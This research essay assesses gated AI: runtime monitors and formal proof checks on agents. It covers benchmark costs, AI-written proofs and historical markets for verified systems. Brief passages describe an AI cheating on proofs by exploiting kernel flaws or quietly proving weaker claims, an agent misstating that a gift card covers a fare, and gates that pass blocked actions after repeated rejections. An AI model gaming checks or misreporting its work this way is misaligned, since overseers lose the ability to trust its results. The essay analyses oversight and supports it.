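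Even a sound formal rule can give wrong results if the record lacks the information it needs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied formal monitors to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. One rule required approval before a payment, but the AgentDojo recordings contained no approvals, so every payment looked like a violation. Their five general rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. A company that wants this kind of gate must first log who approved each action and when.

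A language model can judge things that code cannot, such as whether a customer has agreed to something, but it makes odd mistakes. PolicyGuard's Gemini checker once rejected the reply "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer had not replied with just the word "yes". In another case, the Sonnet checker accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a fare difference, and only the booking system's own check stopped the payment.

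*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate in which code checks dates, amounts and other facts in the records, and a small model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. In a single run of the airline tasks with GPT-4.1, the full gate raised the success rate from 50% to 72%. The code checks alone reached 68%, and the yes-or-no questions alone reached 57.1%. Sending every change back once without judging it gave 50%, the same as no gate.

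That last comparison matters because a gate also gives the agent a second attempt. For another model, gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. Part of the gain that other studies credit to verification may therefore come from the extra attempt. These policy checks also cannot catch every mistake. Of 101 incorrect changes the researchers examined, 42 broke none of the compiled rules, because the agent had followed the policy but not done what the customer asked.

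### How much depends on the model

The same researchers put one gate around eleven different agents, which makes it easier to see the effect of model strength. Their telecom results, given as the share of tasks solved in all three runs, include these:

| Agent | Ungated | Gated | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 17.5% | 6.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.1% | 34.2% | 6.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.9% | 51.8% | 22.9 |
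| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 80.7% | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6% | 82.5% | 7.9 |

The gain was largest for agents in the middle of the capability range. A plausible reason is that weak agents cannot use the feedback consistently, while Opus 5.5, the newest agent tested, made fewer mistakes for the gate to correct. If so, gates will do less to help agents finish tasks as the agents improve, and operators will have to justify gates by the rare violations they still prevent.

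Model strength does not fully explain the poor results Sah and colleagues got. One of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, solved an average of 22.7% of airline tasks in their tests, but in *Think Before You Act* it solved 48% in all three runs without any gate. The two teams used different versions of the benchmark, different simulated customers and different limits on conversation length. The simulated customer alone can decide the outcome, as the telecom gain in *Think Before You Act* disappeared when gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4.1 in that role.

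The studies also define success differently. Sah and colleagues required a conversation free of any violation, whereas Reddy and colleagues looked at the final result. The choice of definition can greatly change the measured success rate. Kang and colleagues audited the order of steps in 160 telecom conversations per system. The plain agent reached the right result by the right procedure in 17.5% of its conversations, PolicyGuard in 13.1% and PolicyGuide in 56.2%.

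### What the checks cost

PolicyGuard added little to the cost of the airline tests. With GPT-5.4, the cost per conversation works out to 6.5 cents with the checker and 5.4 cents without it, an increase of 21%. The increase was about 7% for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. The multiplier k in the cost formula is therefore between 1.07 and 1.21, far below the 2.0 to 2.8 that Sah and colleagues measured in tokens. The checker ran only when the agent tried to change something, which happened once or twice in a typical conversation.

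PolicyGuide's tracker runs after every customer message and costs about 40 cents per conversation, roughly seven times the cost of an entire ungated airline conversation with the same model in the PolicyGuard tests. Smaller judges can reduce the cost of checking. In *Think Before You Act*, the small specialised judge cost less than 0.2 cents per airline task, while GPT-4.1 in the same role cost about 2 cents and gave no better results overall.

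Soteria made customer-service conversations between 1.7 and 6.7 times as expensive, depending on the model, because the agent writes a new plan after each customer message. On the Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, it cut the bill for all four models. The cost of each safely completed task is a better guide for an operator who wants the rules kept. For Opus 4.6, dividing the average bill by the safe success rate gives:

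| Tasks | Cost per attempt, ungated | Cost per attempt, gated | Cost per safe completion, ungated | Cost per safe completion, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.32 | $0.80 | $0.61 | $0.90 |
| Retail | $0.37 | $0.64 | $0.80 | $0.71 |
| Toolathlon | $0.97 | $0.43 | $8.38 | $2.32 |

By this measure, the gate was a net benefit in two of the three settings, even without counting any harm from violations. The table doesn't count the time people spent writing the rules. He et al. spent a few hours on each benchmark and wrote 24 to 41 formulas, but these benchmarks have short, tidy policies.

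The checks' delay was more noticeable than their expense. PolicyGuard raised the average time for an airline task from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT-5.4, from 39 to 58 with Sonnet 4.6, and from 68 to 112 with Gemini. A smaller checking model cut the GPT-5.4 time to 33 seconds, but the share of tasks solved in all four attempts fell from 58% to 52%. Soteria's planning step added a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, and its slowest plans took about 8 seconds. These delays might not bother a customer typing messages, but they might cause problems for other software waiting for a reply.

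### How far the evidence reaches

In their August 2026 review, Dantas and colleagues rated the field's main claims with GRADE, a scale that medical researchers use for the certainty of evidence. Seven of the nine claims, including the verifier tax, got the lowest rating, "very low", which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. Almost none of the studies measured overhead, and only the one by Sah and colleagues supports the claim about the verifier tax. The reviewers rated 6 of the 38 studies at low risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk and 12 at high risk. The other 6 made no claim that the reviewers could rate.

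The review describes runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules. In one study of household agents, monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65%, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. The review's main database search ended in May 2026, before most of the experiments that found gains appeared. Those experiments support the low rating, since their figures differ so much from those of Sah and colleagues. They are not conclusive, because most use the same 50 airline tasks, and some teams wrote or corrected their rules with those tasks in mind.

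Several of the gates also let through actions they had not approved. The gate that Sah and colleagues built let an action through after three rejections, the gate in *Think Before You Act* did so after two, and Reddy and colleagues allowed any action whose check crashed. A gatekeeper in the strict sense would keep blocking these actions, which could lower task success. Sah and colleagues estimated that ending the conversation after the third rejection would have led to only one fewer success in their whole study. The effect could be larger for agents that persist after rejections.

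Most of these agents worked under office rules about matters such as refunds, bookings and files, and the worst outcome in the customer-service tests was a wrong entry in a simulated database. Some research covers physical tasks, including the study of household agents. Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of planning by agents that act in physical settings, and it flagged 94% of violations. But the task-success and cost figures above come from customer service and computer work. They may not apply to an agent that could injure someone, because each accident would do far more harm and the world model would be far harder to write than a cancellation rule.

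None of these experiments put gated and ungated agents in competition for the same customers. PolicyGuard added 13 seconds to a GPT-5.4 conversation, a delay that carried no penalty in a benchmark where the customer always waits but could lose the sale in a market where buyers take the first adequate offer.

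## Whether AI makes formal proof cheap enough

Unlike a runtime check, a proof finished before deployment doesn't delay each action, so it is better suited to a market that rewards quick replies. Until recently, writing one took too much work for almost everyone. Kleppmann (2025) says in *Prediction* that formal methods are uncommon even among engineers of medical devices and aircraft because the proofs are so laborious to write. Language models now write millions of lines of proof. This has reduced the work of proving things about ordinary software, but it has helped much less with proofs about neural networks, and people still have to decide what to prove.

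### Why an untrusted AI can do the work

A formal proof is a chain of small steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check the proof by going through the steps once, but finding it requires picking the right steps from many that lead nowhere. If a proof is 20 steps long and there are ten possible moves at each point, a blind search might have to try 10²⁰ sequences, whereas the checker reads 20 steps. Human experts and language models do far better because they can guess which moves are promising, but many of their attempts still fail.

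People write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). In many of them, a small core called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. If a language model invents a false step, the kernel rejects the proof, and the only loss is computing time. Most AI output lacks this protection because a person has to judge it, and a tired reviewer can accept a wrong answer that is fluently written.

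An AI could still cheat in two ways. It could exploit a flaw in the kernel. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that researchers now raise this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs, and that they increasingly validate those proofs with a separate tool. The AI could also quietly prove something weaker than what people asked for. Hickey (2026) guarded against this in his own project, described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, by forbidding agents to change the statements they are trying to prove.

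Checking a proof takes much less computation than searching for one, but the amount is still significant at the scale AI now works at. In her revised plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann expects proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far, and today's proof software was designed for human users. She wants checkers that run in parallel, close to the AI that writes the proofs, and re-check only what has changed.

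### What proof used to cost

The usual reference point is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code.

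CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine code, was less extreme. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The Dafny language reduces the work further by using an automatic solver for routine proof steps. But when the solver gets stuck, the programmer has to supply hints, and most programmers have never learned the logic needed to write them.

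These prices also covered only one version of one program. Hickey, who spent fifteen years building formal reasoning systems, writes that a change in requirements used to mean redoing much of the verification. Effort also rose steeply with program size, so verifying a large commercial system was infeasible.

### What AI systems have proved

The verification company Galois found Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, surprisingly good at formal proof when the agent was new. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the agent completed many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to act as "project manager".

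By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In the process, it found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The average per library is about 1.5 million lines, seven times the length of the entire seL4 proof.

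The comparison overstates the newer work's achievement. The seL4 team proved that their kernel does what its specification requires, whereas the Anthropic proofs, as Keles describes them, are about whether a program crashes. A program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. Proof length is also no longer a good measure of effort, since there is little pressure to keep machine-written proofs short.

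The Anthropic proofs have an advantage over most earlier ones because they cover the compiled code, the instructions the processor runs. Even if the source code is proved correct, a compiler bug can make the program run incorrectly, and compilers have many bugs. Keles adds that engineers then need only one mathematical model of the machine, instead of one for each programming language, though they must still trust that model and a description of how Linux runs programs.

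Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the Signal messaging app, down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the total at about 6.5 million lines and notes that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's software library.

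Hickey's project is more informative about labour. In five weeks of evenings and weekends, using consumer AI subscriptions, he directed five long-running AI agents that produced a compiler, a small program for running several tasks at once, and a processor design that he submitted for manufacture. The Lean code comes to about 22,000 lines. No human reviewed any of the proofs, but no incorrect proof got into the record. During two weeks of the mathematical work, the kernel and the agents' checks on one another caught errors numbered up to 256, including claims with the wrong scope and outdated citations.

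Those five weeks are not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years. Hickey is a formal-methods specialist, calls the chip design modest and doesn't claim that others would get the same results. The verification is also uneven. Of the 902 one-bit memory cells in the design he first submitted, 288 came from descriptions that Lean had checked, and AI agents wrote the other 614 directly in a hardware language.

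In Galois' *High Voltage* project, which RAND conceived and funded, Galois and the company Math, Inc. are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the code Linux machines use to set up encrypted connections. At seL4's rate, this would take nearly three person-years. The code is already in use and was not designed for verification, so a successful proof would be better evidence about existing software than a proof of a system that was.

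AI has also made progress on proofs in mathematics. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* lists three problems posed by Paul Erdős that AI-assisted systems helped solve within a year, and mentions AI translations of Fields Medal-winning proofs into Lean. Hickey cites a 91,000-line verified library on the gaps between prime numbers and a 986,000-line body of economics generated by a language model. These results show that AI can find long and difficult proofs, but they are weaker evidence about gatekeepers, because operators of hospitals and power grids lack the exact definitions that mathematicians start from.

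### Why ARIA stopped paying for the skill

In November 2025, before most of these results existed, this trend led ARIA to drop an £18 million plan to develop AI that could do the modelling and proving a gatekeeper needs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that he now expected many of the required skills to arrive soon "by default". Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, and they stopped the selection and moved the money to tools for building and checking formal models.

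The forecast has held up well for proof writing. Anthropic and Google produced their 2026 results with general models and their own money. Dalrymple also had reason to expect continued progress, because a proof checker gives AI developers a training signal that is hard to cheat. A proof has to cover every case, so a program can't pass by handling only selected cases, as it can with a set of tests.

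However, the objection that gated AI could not compete economically is still unresolved. Models that write proofs make the objection cheaper to test, but someone still has to build a gated system and compare it with an ungated one.

### Verified software can run fast

Verified software need not be slow, though buyers sometimes assume it must be. The runtime checks on AI agents did add seconds, but a finished proof adds nothing to the program that would slow it down. Proof can even allow a faster program, because engineers can try an aggressive optimisation and prove that the result still behaves like the simple version.

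Amazon Web Services' authorisation engine is itself a kind of gate, deciding about a billion times a second whether a customer request may go ahead. Chakarov and colleagues spent four years building a verified replacement in Dafny, which they describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2024). When they deployed it in 2024, it ran three times as fast as the old engine. Amazon also reported that year that verified code for RSA, a common digital signature method, had increased signatures per second on its Graviton2 chips by 33% to 94%, depending on key length.

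Much of each gain came from rewriting and tuning old code, which a company could do without a proof. The proof added the confidence to change a program that many customers depend on. The examples also concern short, exact rules about permissions and arithmetic. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Byron Cook of Amazon discusses extending this kind of automated reasoning to policy checks and guardrails for AI agents, where the rules are seldom so exact.

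### Proofs about the AI itself

Most of the 2026 results concern programs that people or AI agents wrote as code. But a static check on an AI controller has to prove something about a neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, dismisses this approach as a nonstarter. It cites a method that produced compact proofs about toy networks on a toy problem. The work required grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, so a network ten times as wide would need almost a thousand times as much.

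Ammann's plan is more hopeful about controllers for physical systems. Instead of reasoning through everything a network might do, an AI can search for a compact certificate of safety. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It gives each state x of the system a number V(x), which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If f(x) is the state that follows x under the controller, the certificate has to satisfy

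V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target.

The system then always moves to lower values of V and, under mild technical conditions, settles at the target. A verifier only has to check single steps rather than every possible future. A second neural network can learn V when no person could write it down. Checking V takes much less computation than searching for it, but the verifier must still prove the inequality for every state, which may be hard for a system as large as a national grid.

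Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the network unproved and verifying the software around it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification ninth in importance, suggests proving that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that access controls limit which files a process can read or write. AI-written proofs suit this work well, as they do the verification of a runtime gate, which is ordinary code and often short. Making proofs easier to write therefore favours designs like the black-box Simplex architecture, which need no proof about the network.

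### Faster proof and faster rivals

The progress that makes proofs cheaper also makes ungated AI faster, so what counts is the difference between them. Suppose an AI takes w days to write a program and q days to prove it correct, and people take u days to write and approve the specification. Without a proof, people may instead spend r days reviewing the program. If AI becomes m times faster at both writing and proving while people work at the same speed, the totals are

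with a proof: (w + q)/m + u

without a proof: w/m + r.

The table uses made-up values of w = 10, q = 20, u = 2 and r = 5.

| AI speed-up (m) | Days with a proof | Days with human review | Days with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 0.1 |

Hickey's central claim about his own work is that proof starts out twice as slow as human review and ends up twice as fast. A person who has to read everything an AI produces can't keep up with it. The proof checker removes the reader from this slowest part of the process, so verification speeds up the work.

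How proved software compares with unchecked software depends on whether a firm cares about the difference in days or the ratio. The difference shrinks from 22 days to about two, which matters to a customer who pays by the day. But the ratio rises from about 3 to 23, so a rival that skips checking could release 23 versions in the time it takes to release one proved version. Faster proof would then barely help. Even if proof took no time, the total would fall only from 2.3 days to 2.1, because the remaining time goes on the specification.

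Firms do skip the review. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the spread of "vibe coding", in which developers accept AI-written code after little or no inspection. They save time at first, but any bugs that reach customers later harm the firm or the customers. A firm that writes a specification can narrow the gap by reusing it. Two days of specification work spread over ten versions come to 0.2 days per version, and the total at the highest speed falls to half a day.

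### Specifications are still expensive

Whether people can write specifications faster with AI therefore matters more than further progress in proof. Dantas and colleagues found that only a quarter to a third of translations kept their meaning, but that rate is probably a weak guide to current models, because it comes from a single benchmark and models have improved a great deal since. VIGIL caught nearly all the violations in its 2026 tests, which it could not have done if most of its translated rules had been wrong. But Dantas and colleagues warn that translations tend to have valid syntax even when the meaning is wrong, so an error like the missing word "bulk" in one of VIGIL's rules can go unnoticed.

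People's requests are vague, which is part of the difficulty. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping a single 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. An AI can write a correct program and a valid proof for either reading, but only the person who asked knows which one they meant.

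Even experts overlook gaps in a formal statement. Reviewers rated as "strong" a specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that the result contain no repeats and that

x in result ⇒ x in both lists.

An empty result always satisfies this implication, so a program that always returned nothing would pass. The specification must also require the converse. Similarly, the rule "every payment goes to an approved supplier" would allow an AI purchasing agent to pay the same invoice twice.

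Lahiri's team caught the error automatically, with a method that needs only examples of correct behaviour. It checks whether the specification accepts each example, then alters the outputs to make them wrong and counts how many of the wrong ones the specification rejects. A gate refuses safe actions if its specification rejects correct examples, and lets harmful actions through if its specification accepts wrong ones. The method's results depend on the quality of the examples, which someone also has to supply.

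AI can also generate better questions for users. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the right one. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% after a few yes-or-no answers, but the tasks were short benchmark problems. Lahiri says researchers do not yet know how to specify software with many interacting parts, or how to handle requests to change existing software, which are the most common kind.

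Formal specifications are easiest to write when a precise standard already exists. A system called 3DGen turned the published descriptions of 20 network data formats into formal specifications, from which a compiler generated provably correct code. Most software has no such standard, a problem Mike Dodds discusses in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what the engine must do, but no formula defines a good seat. By that comparison, engineers could formally specify much more of grid balancing than of office work.

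There is also reason to expect the gap between AI's ability at proof and its ability at specification to widen. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Proof search is about as verifiable as a task can be, since the kernel checks every attempt. Choosing a specification is mostly open-ended, because no program can determine whether a rule captures what the affected people want. If the gap keeps growing, almost all the work of building a gate will eventually be human judgement about rules and world models.

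Hickey spends nearly all human effort there. Before any work begins, he writes the objective in ordinary prose, has AI agents check it for gaps and contradictions, answers their questions in a recorded interview and fixes the criteria for success. At the end, the agents restate what they proved in simpler terms, and Lean checks that the original theorem implies the simpler version, so the reader may see a weaker claim than the one proved but never a stronger one. This process took discipline, even though Hickey is a specialist and was working alone on a system that could not injure anyone.

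Careful review is getting scarcer as the number of proofs grows. Specialists examined seL4 and CompCert for years, built other systems on them and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and the number of people able to judge whether its definitions are meaningful has not grown to match. A buyer who sees that label on a new product now has to ask which properties were proved, and for which model of the world.

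## Where formally verified systems have won and lost buyers

Companies have been trying to sell formally verified systems since the 1980s. Most buyers chose something cheaper, but a few, mainly in transport, insisted on proof and still pay for it. This history helps test the claim that gated AI would survive only in a few fields, although for most of that time proof cost far more than it does now.

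### The Orange Book and Digital's security kernel

In the early 1980s, the US military wanted computers that could hold secret and unclassified files at once without mixing them up. In 1983, the National Security Agency's computer security centre published criteria for rating commercial systems in seven classes. The volume became known as the Orange Book for its cover. For the top class, A1, a manufacturer needed a mathematical model of the security policy, a formal specification of the design and a proof that the design obeyed the policy. The evidence that the code matched the design could be informal, so the software itself was not necessarily verified.

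The government expected manufacturers to pay for development and recover the money through sales. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, began work in 1981 on a security kernel for its VAX machines. The kernel ran several ordinary operating systems side by side, each at its own classification level, and kept them apart. Customers were testing it by 1989, but Digital cancelled it in 1990, before it went on sale.

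Steven Lipner, who led the work at Digital, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie both trace the cancellation mainly to weak demand, Lipner in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) and MacKenzie in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). Export controls made things worse, because the US treated computers with such high ratings much like weapons. Customers were also moving from shared minicomputers to networked workstations during those nine years.

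Digital was also competing with its own ordinary operating system, VMS, which had earned a C2 rating in 1986. C2 was a much lower class that involved no formal proof. A 1987 federal policy then gave agencies five years to reach C2, a target known as "C2 by '92", which they could meet with software they already owned. The policy created demand for C2, the lowest rating that satisfied it, and only a handful of products ever reached A1.

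### High ratings that other countries ignored

During the 1990s, the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, an international standard with seven assurance levels. Only level 7 requires a formally verified design. Some vendors in the 1990s reported spending between $1 million and $2.5 million even on evaluations comparable to level 4.

Under an agreement from 2000, member countries accepted each other's certificates only up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to level 2, except for products evaluated against jointly written requirements. So a firm that paid for level 6 or 7 got little for the extra money in most foreign markets.

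The US government lost interest too. In 2008 it certified Integrity-178B, an aircraft operating system made by Green Hills Software, at an enhanced version of level 6. Three years later, the National Security Agency withdrew the requirements behind that certificate, saying that meeting them did not give enough confidence about the larger system where the product is installed. The same objection applies to gated AI, since a perfect gate is of little use if the AI can reach the payment system by another route.

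Smart cards were an exception, and European governments still recognise each other's smart card certificates up to level 7. The chip in a bank card or passport runs a small program with a few fixed functions, its issuer suffers if someone forges it, and replacing millions of cards is expensive.

### The Paris metro

RATP, the Paris transport operator, adopted formal proof because it needed more capacity. Its crowded RER A line had a train every two and a half minutes, and RATP wanted one every two minutes to avoid building another line. This required software to supervise the trains' speed and spacing. Engineers tested the software and proved parts of it correct before it entered service in 1989.

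RATP required formal proof of the safety-critical software for Line 14, which opened in 1998 without drivers. The supplier, Matra Transport, used the B method, which the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial devised. Engineers begin with an abstract specification, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. They rewrite it in stages, each closer to a working program, and prove that each new version satisfies the one before it. A program then translates the final version into ordinary code.

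Abrial reported the proof effort in a 2007 review, *Formal Methods: Theory Becoming Practice*. The metro software had 86,000 lines of code and generated 27,800 statements to prove. A program proved about 92% of them automatically, and people spent 7.1 person-months on the rest. That is far less than the 20 person-years for seL4, which has a tenth as much code. The comparison favors the metro, because its engineers wrote the software to be provable and the figure leaves out their work on the specification. A later driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport had nearly twice as much code as the metro but took 4.6 person-months of manual proof.

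Matra recovered some of the expense by dropping the proved software's unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. Engineers found no errors in that software during later testing or the first years of service.

It helped that RATP runs the trains it buys and would have to deal with any accident itself. A metro line also lasts for decades, and the rules for keeping trains apart hardly change. No supplier could undercut Matra with an unproved system, because RATP would not have accepted one. Siemens later took over Matra's business and sold systems developed with the same method to other cities, including New York.

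### Proof in place of tests on aircraft

Aviation regulators accept software under the guideline DO-178, which sets objectives according to how dangerous a failure would be. For the most critical software, tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. In 2011, the standards bodies behind the guideline published a supplement, DO-333, that lets manufacturers meet some of these objectives through formal analysis. A manufacturer must show that its method never reports a false property as true, and must still run tests on the real hardware.

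Airbus began replacing some unit tests with proofs in the early 2000s, before the supplement existed. In 2003, an analysis program called Astrée automatically proved that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the A340 contained no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero. The analysis took an hour and twenty minutes on a PC. Code without run-time errors can still fly an aircraft badly, but testing alone has no realistic chance of ruling those errors out.

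The buyers here are aircraft manufacturers, which must get their software certified whether or not they use formal proof. Proof replaces work they would otherwise pay for, and certification takes several years, which leaves time for a few months of analysis. Even so, DO-333 is optional, and manufacturers still rely mostly on tests.

### HACMS and the helicopter

In 2012, the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, or HACMS, to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. A team of professional attackers first took control of an ordinary quadcopter and an unmanned version of the Little Bird helicopter. Engineers then rebuilt important parts of both vehicles' software with formally verified components, including seL4 on the helicopter.

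On the helicopter, the attackers had six weeks, the source code and access from inside the camera's computer system. They could crash the camera software but could not reach the flight controls. The camera still ran ordinary, unverified Linux, and the engineers' proofs covered the barrier isolating it. This makes HACMS the closest of these precedents to a gate around an untrusted AI. Ammann also cites later tests in which the verified components withstood attacks on a helicopter with people aboard.

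Adoption was much slower. DARPA had paid for a demonstration, and nobody was obliged to buy the result. Kathleen Fisher, who launched HACMS, now runs ARIA. Nine years after HACMS ended, ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals still described formal methods as historically too slow, expensive and dependent on experts for wide use.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Four conditions explain much of the difference between these cases: a specification that stays the same for years, a buyer who bears the loss from a failure, a product that changes slowly, and no acceptable unverified alternative.

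| Case | Stable specification | Buyer bears the loss | Slow product cycle | No unverified alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital's kernel | Yes | Yes | No | No | Cancelled before sale |
| High-level certification of general products | Partly | Partly | No | No | Governments retreated |
| Smart cards | Yes | Largely | Yes | Partly | Still in use |
| Paris metro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted and exported |
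| Avionics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Replaces some tests |
| HACMS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Technical success, slow adoption |

These are only a few cases, and it is easy to find conditions that fit once the outcomes are known. Still, bearing the loss was not enough to make the military buy in either of its two cases. Whether an alternative was available seems to have mattered most. Buyers can remove the alternative themselves, as RATP did, so this condition depends partly on policy.

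Amazon's verified authorisation engine is an exception to the pattern. Amazon had a working unverified engine and changes its software constantly, yet it switched to the verified one, which was also faster. A verified product that is better in ways customers already care about may need little protection from its rivals. Amazon was also its own customer, so it did not have to persuade anyone else that the proof was worth having.

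By these standards, an office assistant is a poor candidate for a gate. Its tasks change from day to day, other people bear the consequences of some of its mistakes, new models appear every few months, and ungated assistants are widely available. A power grid controller looks like a better candidate because it is much more similar to the metro.

The comparison with Digital is too pessimistic about how much work verification takes. Digital had to verify the product itself, so every new feature required more proof. A runtime gate can stay in place while the operator swaps one AI for another, provided the rules and the world model still hold. AI-written proofs would also shorten a nine-year project considerably. But even with faster proofs, Digital's buyers could still have bought a cheaper product that satisfied the rules.

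### ARIA's search for a first customer

ARIA tried to find customers for gated AI directly. In his first plan, Dalrymple wrote that a system's safety does not matter unless people will accept it in place of less safe alternatives. His August 2024 call for applications set seven criteria for a suitable first use:

- The problem comes in a range of sizes, from simple to very complex.
- Scientists already understand it in principle, so the difficulty lies in the number of moving parts.
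- It is predictable, in that small measurement errors do not swamp the forecast.
- Unreliability is a serious barrier to using AI.
- The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
- Full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.
- There is an existing method to compare with.

The second and third criteria come close to requiring a stable specification, and the fourth requires a field with no acceptable unverified AI. The value criterion is less of a step up from the first plan's hundreds of millions of pounds a year than it looks, since a benefit of £300 million a year comes to £3 billion in a decade. None of the criteria concern who pays for an accident or how quickly the product changes. However, the call invited end users to apply alongside developers, and developers were judged partly on whether they had a credible route to deployment.

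The first phase offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to learn what customers needed and to write models and specifications by hand. In the second, ARIA would have given roughly £8 million to two to four teams to build a proof of concept and then a product. The most ambitious target was for an operator to be using a gated system in its daily work by 2028.

ARIA funded nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The projects covered several of the fields ARIA had named, which included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. One project, SAGEflex, was in energy. Lindus Health, a company that runs clinical trials, worked with the Oxford computer scientist Nobuko Yoshida on AI that helps design them, according to Clinical Insider's *Lindus receives UK funding for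 safe AI trial design optimization project* (2025). Clinical Trials Arena reports that the partners expected the work to cut the time and expense of setting up a trial.

The fullest public account of what a team learned is about the start-up HASH's work on drug supply chains. HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library of mathematical models of their processes and picked out the most promising uses, according to ARIA's programme page. It is now working on pilots with industrial partners. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), two of the start-up's leaders describe company data as messy, incomplete and often missing the decisions that matter most. Much of the missing knowledge exists only in employees' heads. A process that looks like ten steps on a chart may have 50 steps and 20 branches. People also used words such as "model" and "specification" in quite different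 senses, sometimes without anyone noticing for a while.

These are useful findings about what it takes to write a world model, but they do not show whether a gated system performs better than the method it would replace. ARIA's own account of the work includes no figures on this.

*GridAnchor* (2026), a study from outside the programme, gives a rough idea of how much energy checking might waste on a grid, although it uses no formal proof. AI agents ran a simulated grid over 16 test days, with and without checks on their actions. Without checks, they carried out about 38 "hallucinated" actions per run and left parts of the grid outside the permitted range 0.07% of the time. With the full set of checks, neither happened, but the system curtailed 32.7 megawatt-hours, 8.9% more than an ideal controller that knew the true state of the grid. A simpler safety filter also prevented every violation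 but curtailed 50 megawatt-hours, about two-thirds more than the ideal.

An 8.9% increase in waste seems tolerable for a grid operator that wants no violations. But several simpler detectors, combined with the same method of correcting actions, did almost as well. Two of them left parts of the grid out of range only 0.0002% of the time, and over 16 days their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the full system. An operator might reasonably settle for one of those, so formal proof may have to compete with simpler checks even on a power grid.

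### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA never ran the second phase. It let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few of the strongest, but dropped the planned call for applications to physical systems. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than offering everyone a general-purpose chatbot. This plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved the assumption wrong. It did not blame a lack of customers. A gated grid controller could still be worth having when dangerous models are on the open market, but its success would do less to protect anyone from ungated AI.

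The cancellation therefore leaves open whether gated AI can succeed commercially. No gated product got far enough for a customer to refuse it, so the cancellation does not count as a failure in the market, but the programme had no commercial successes either.

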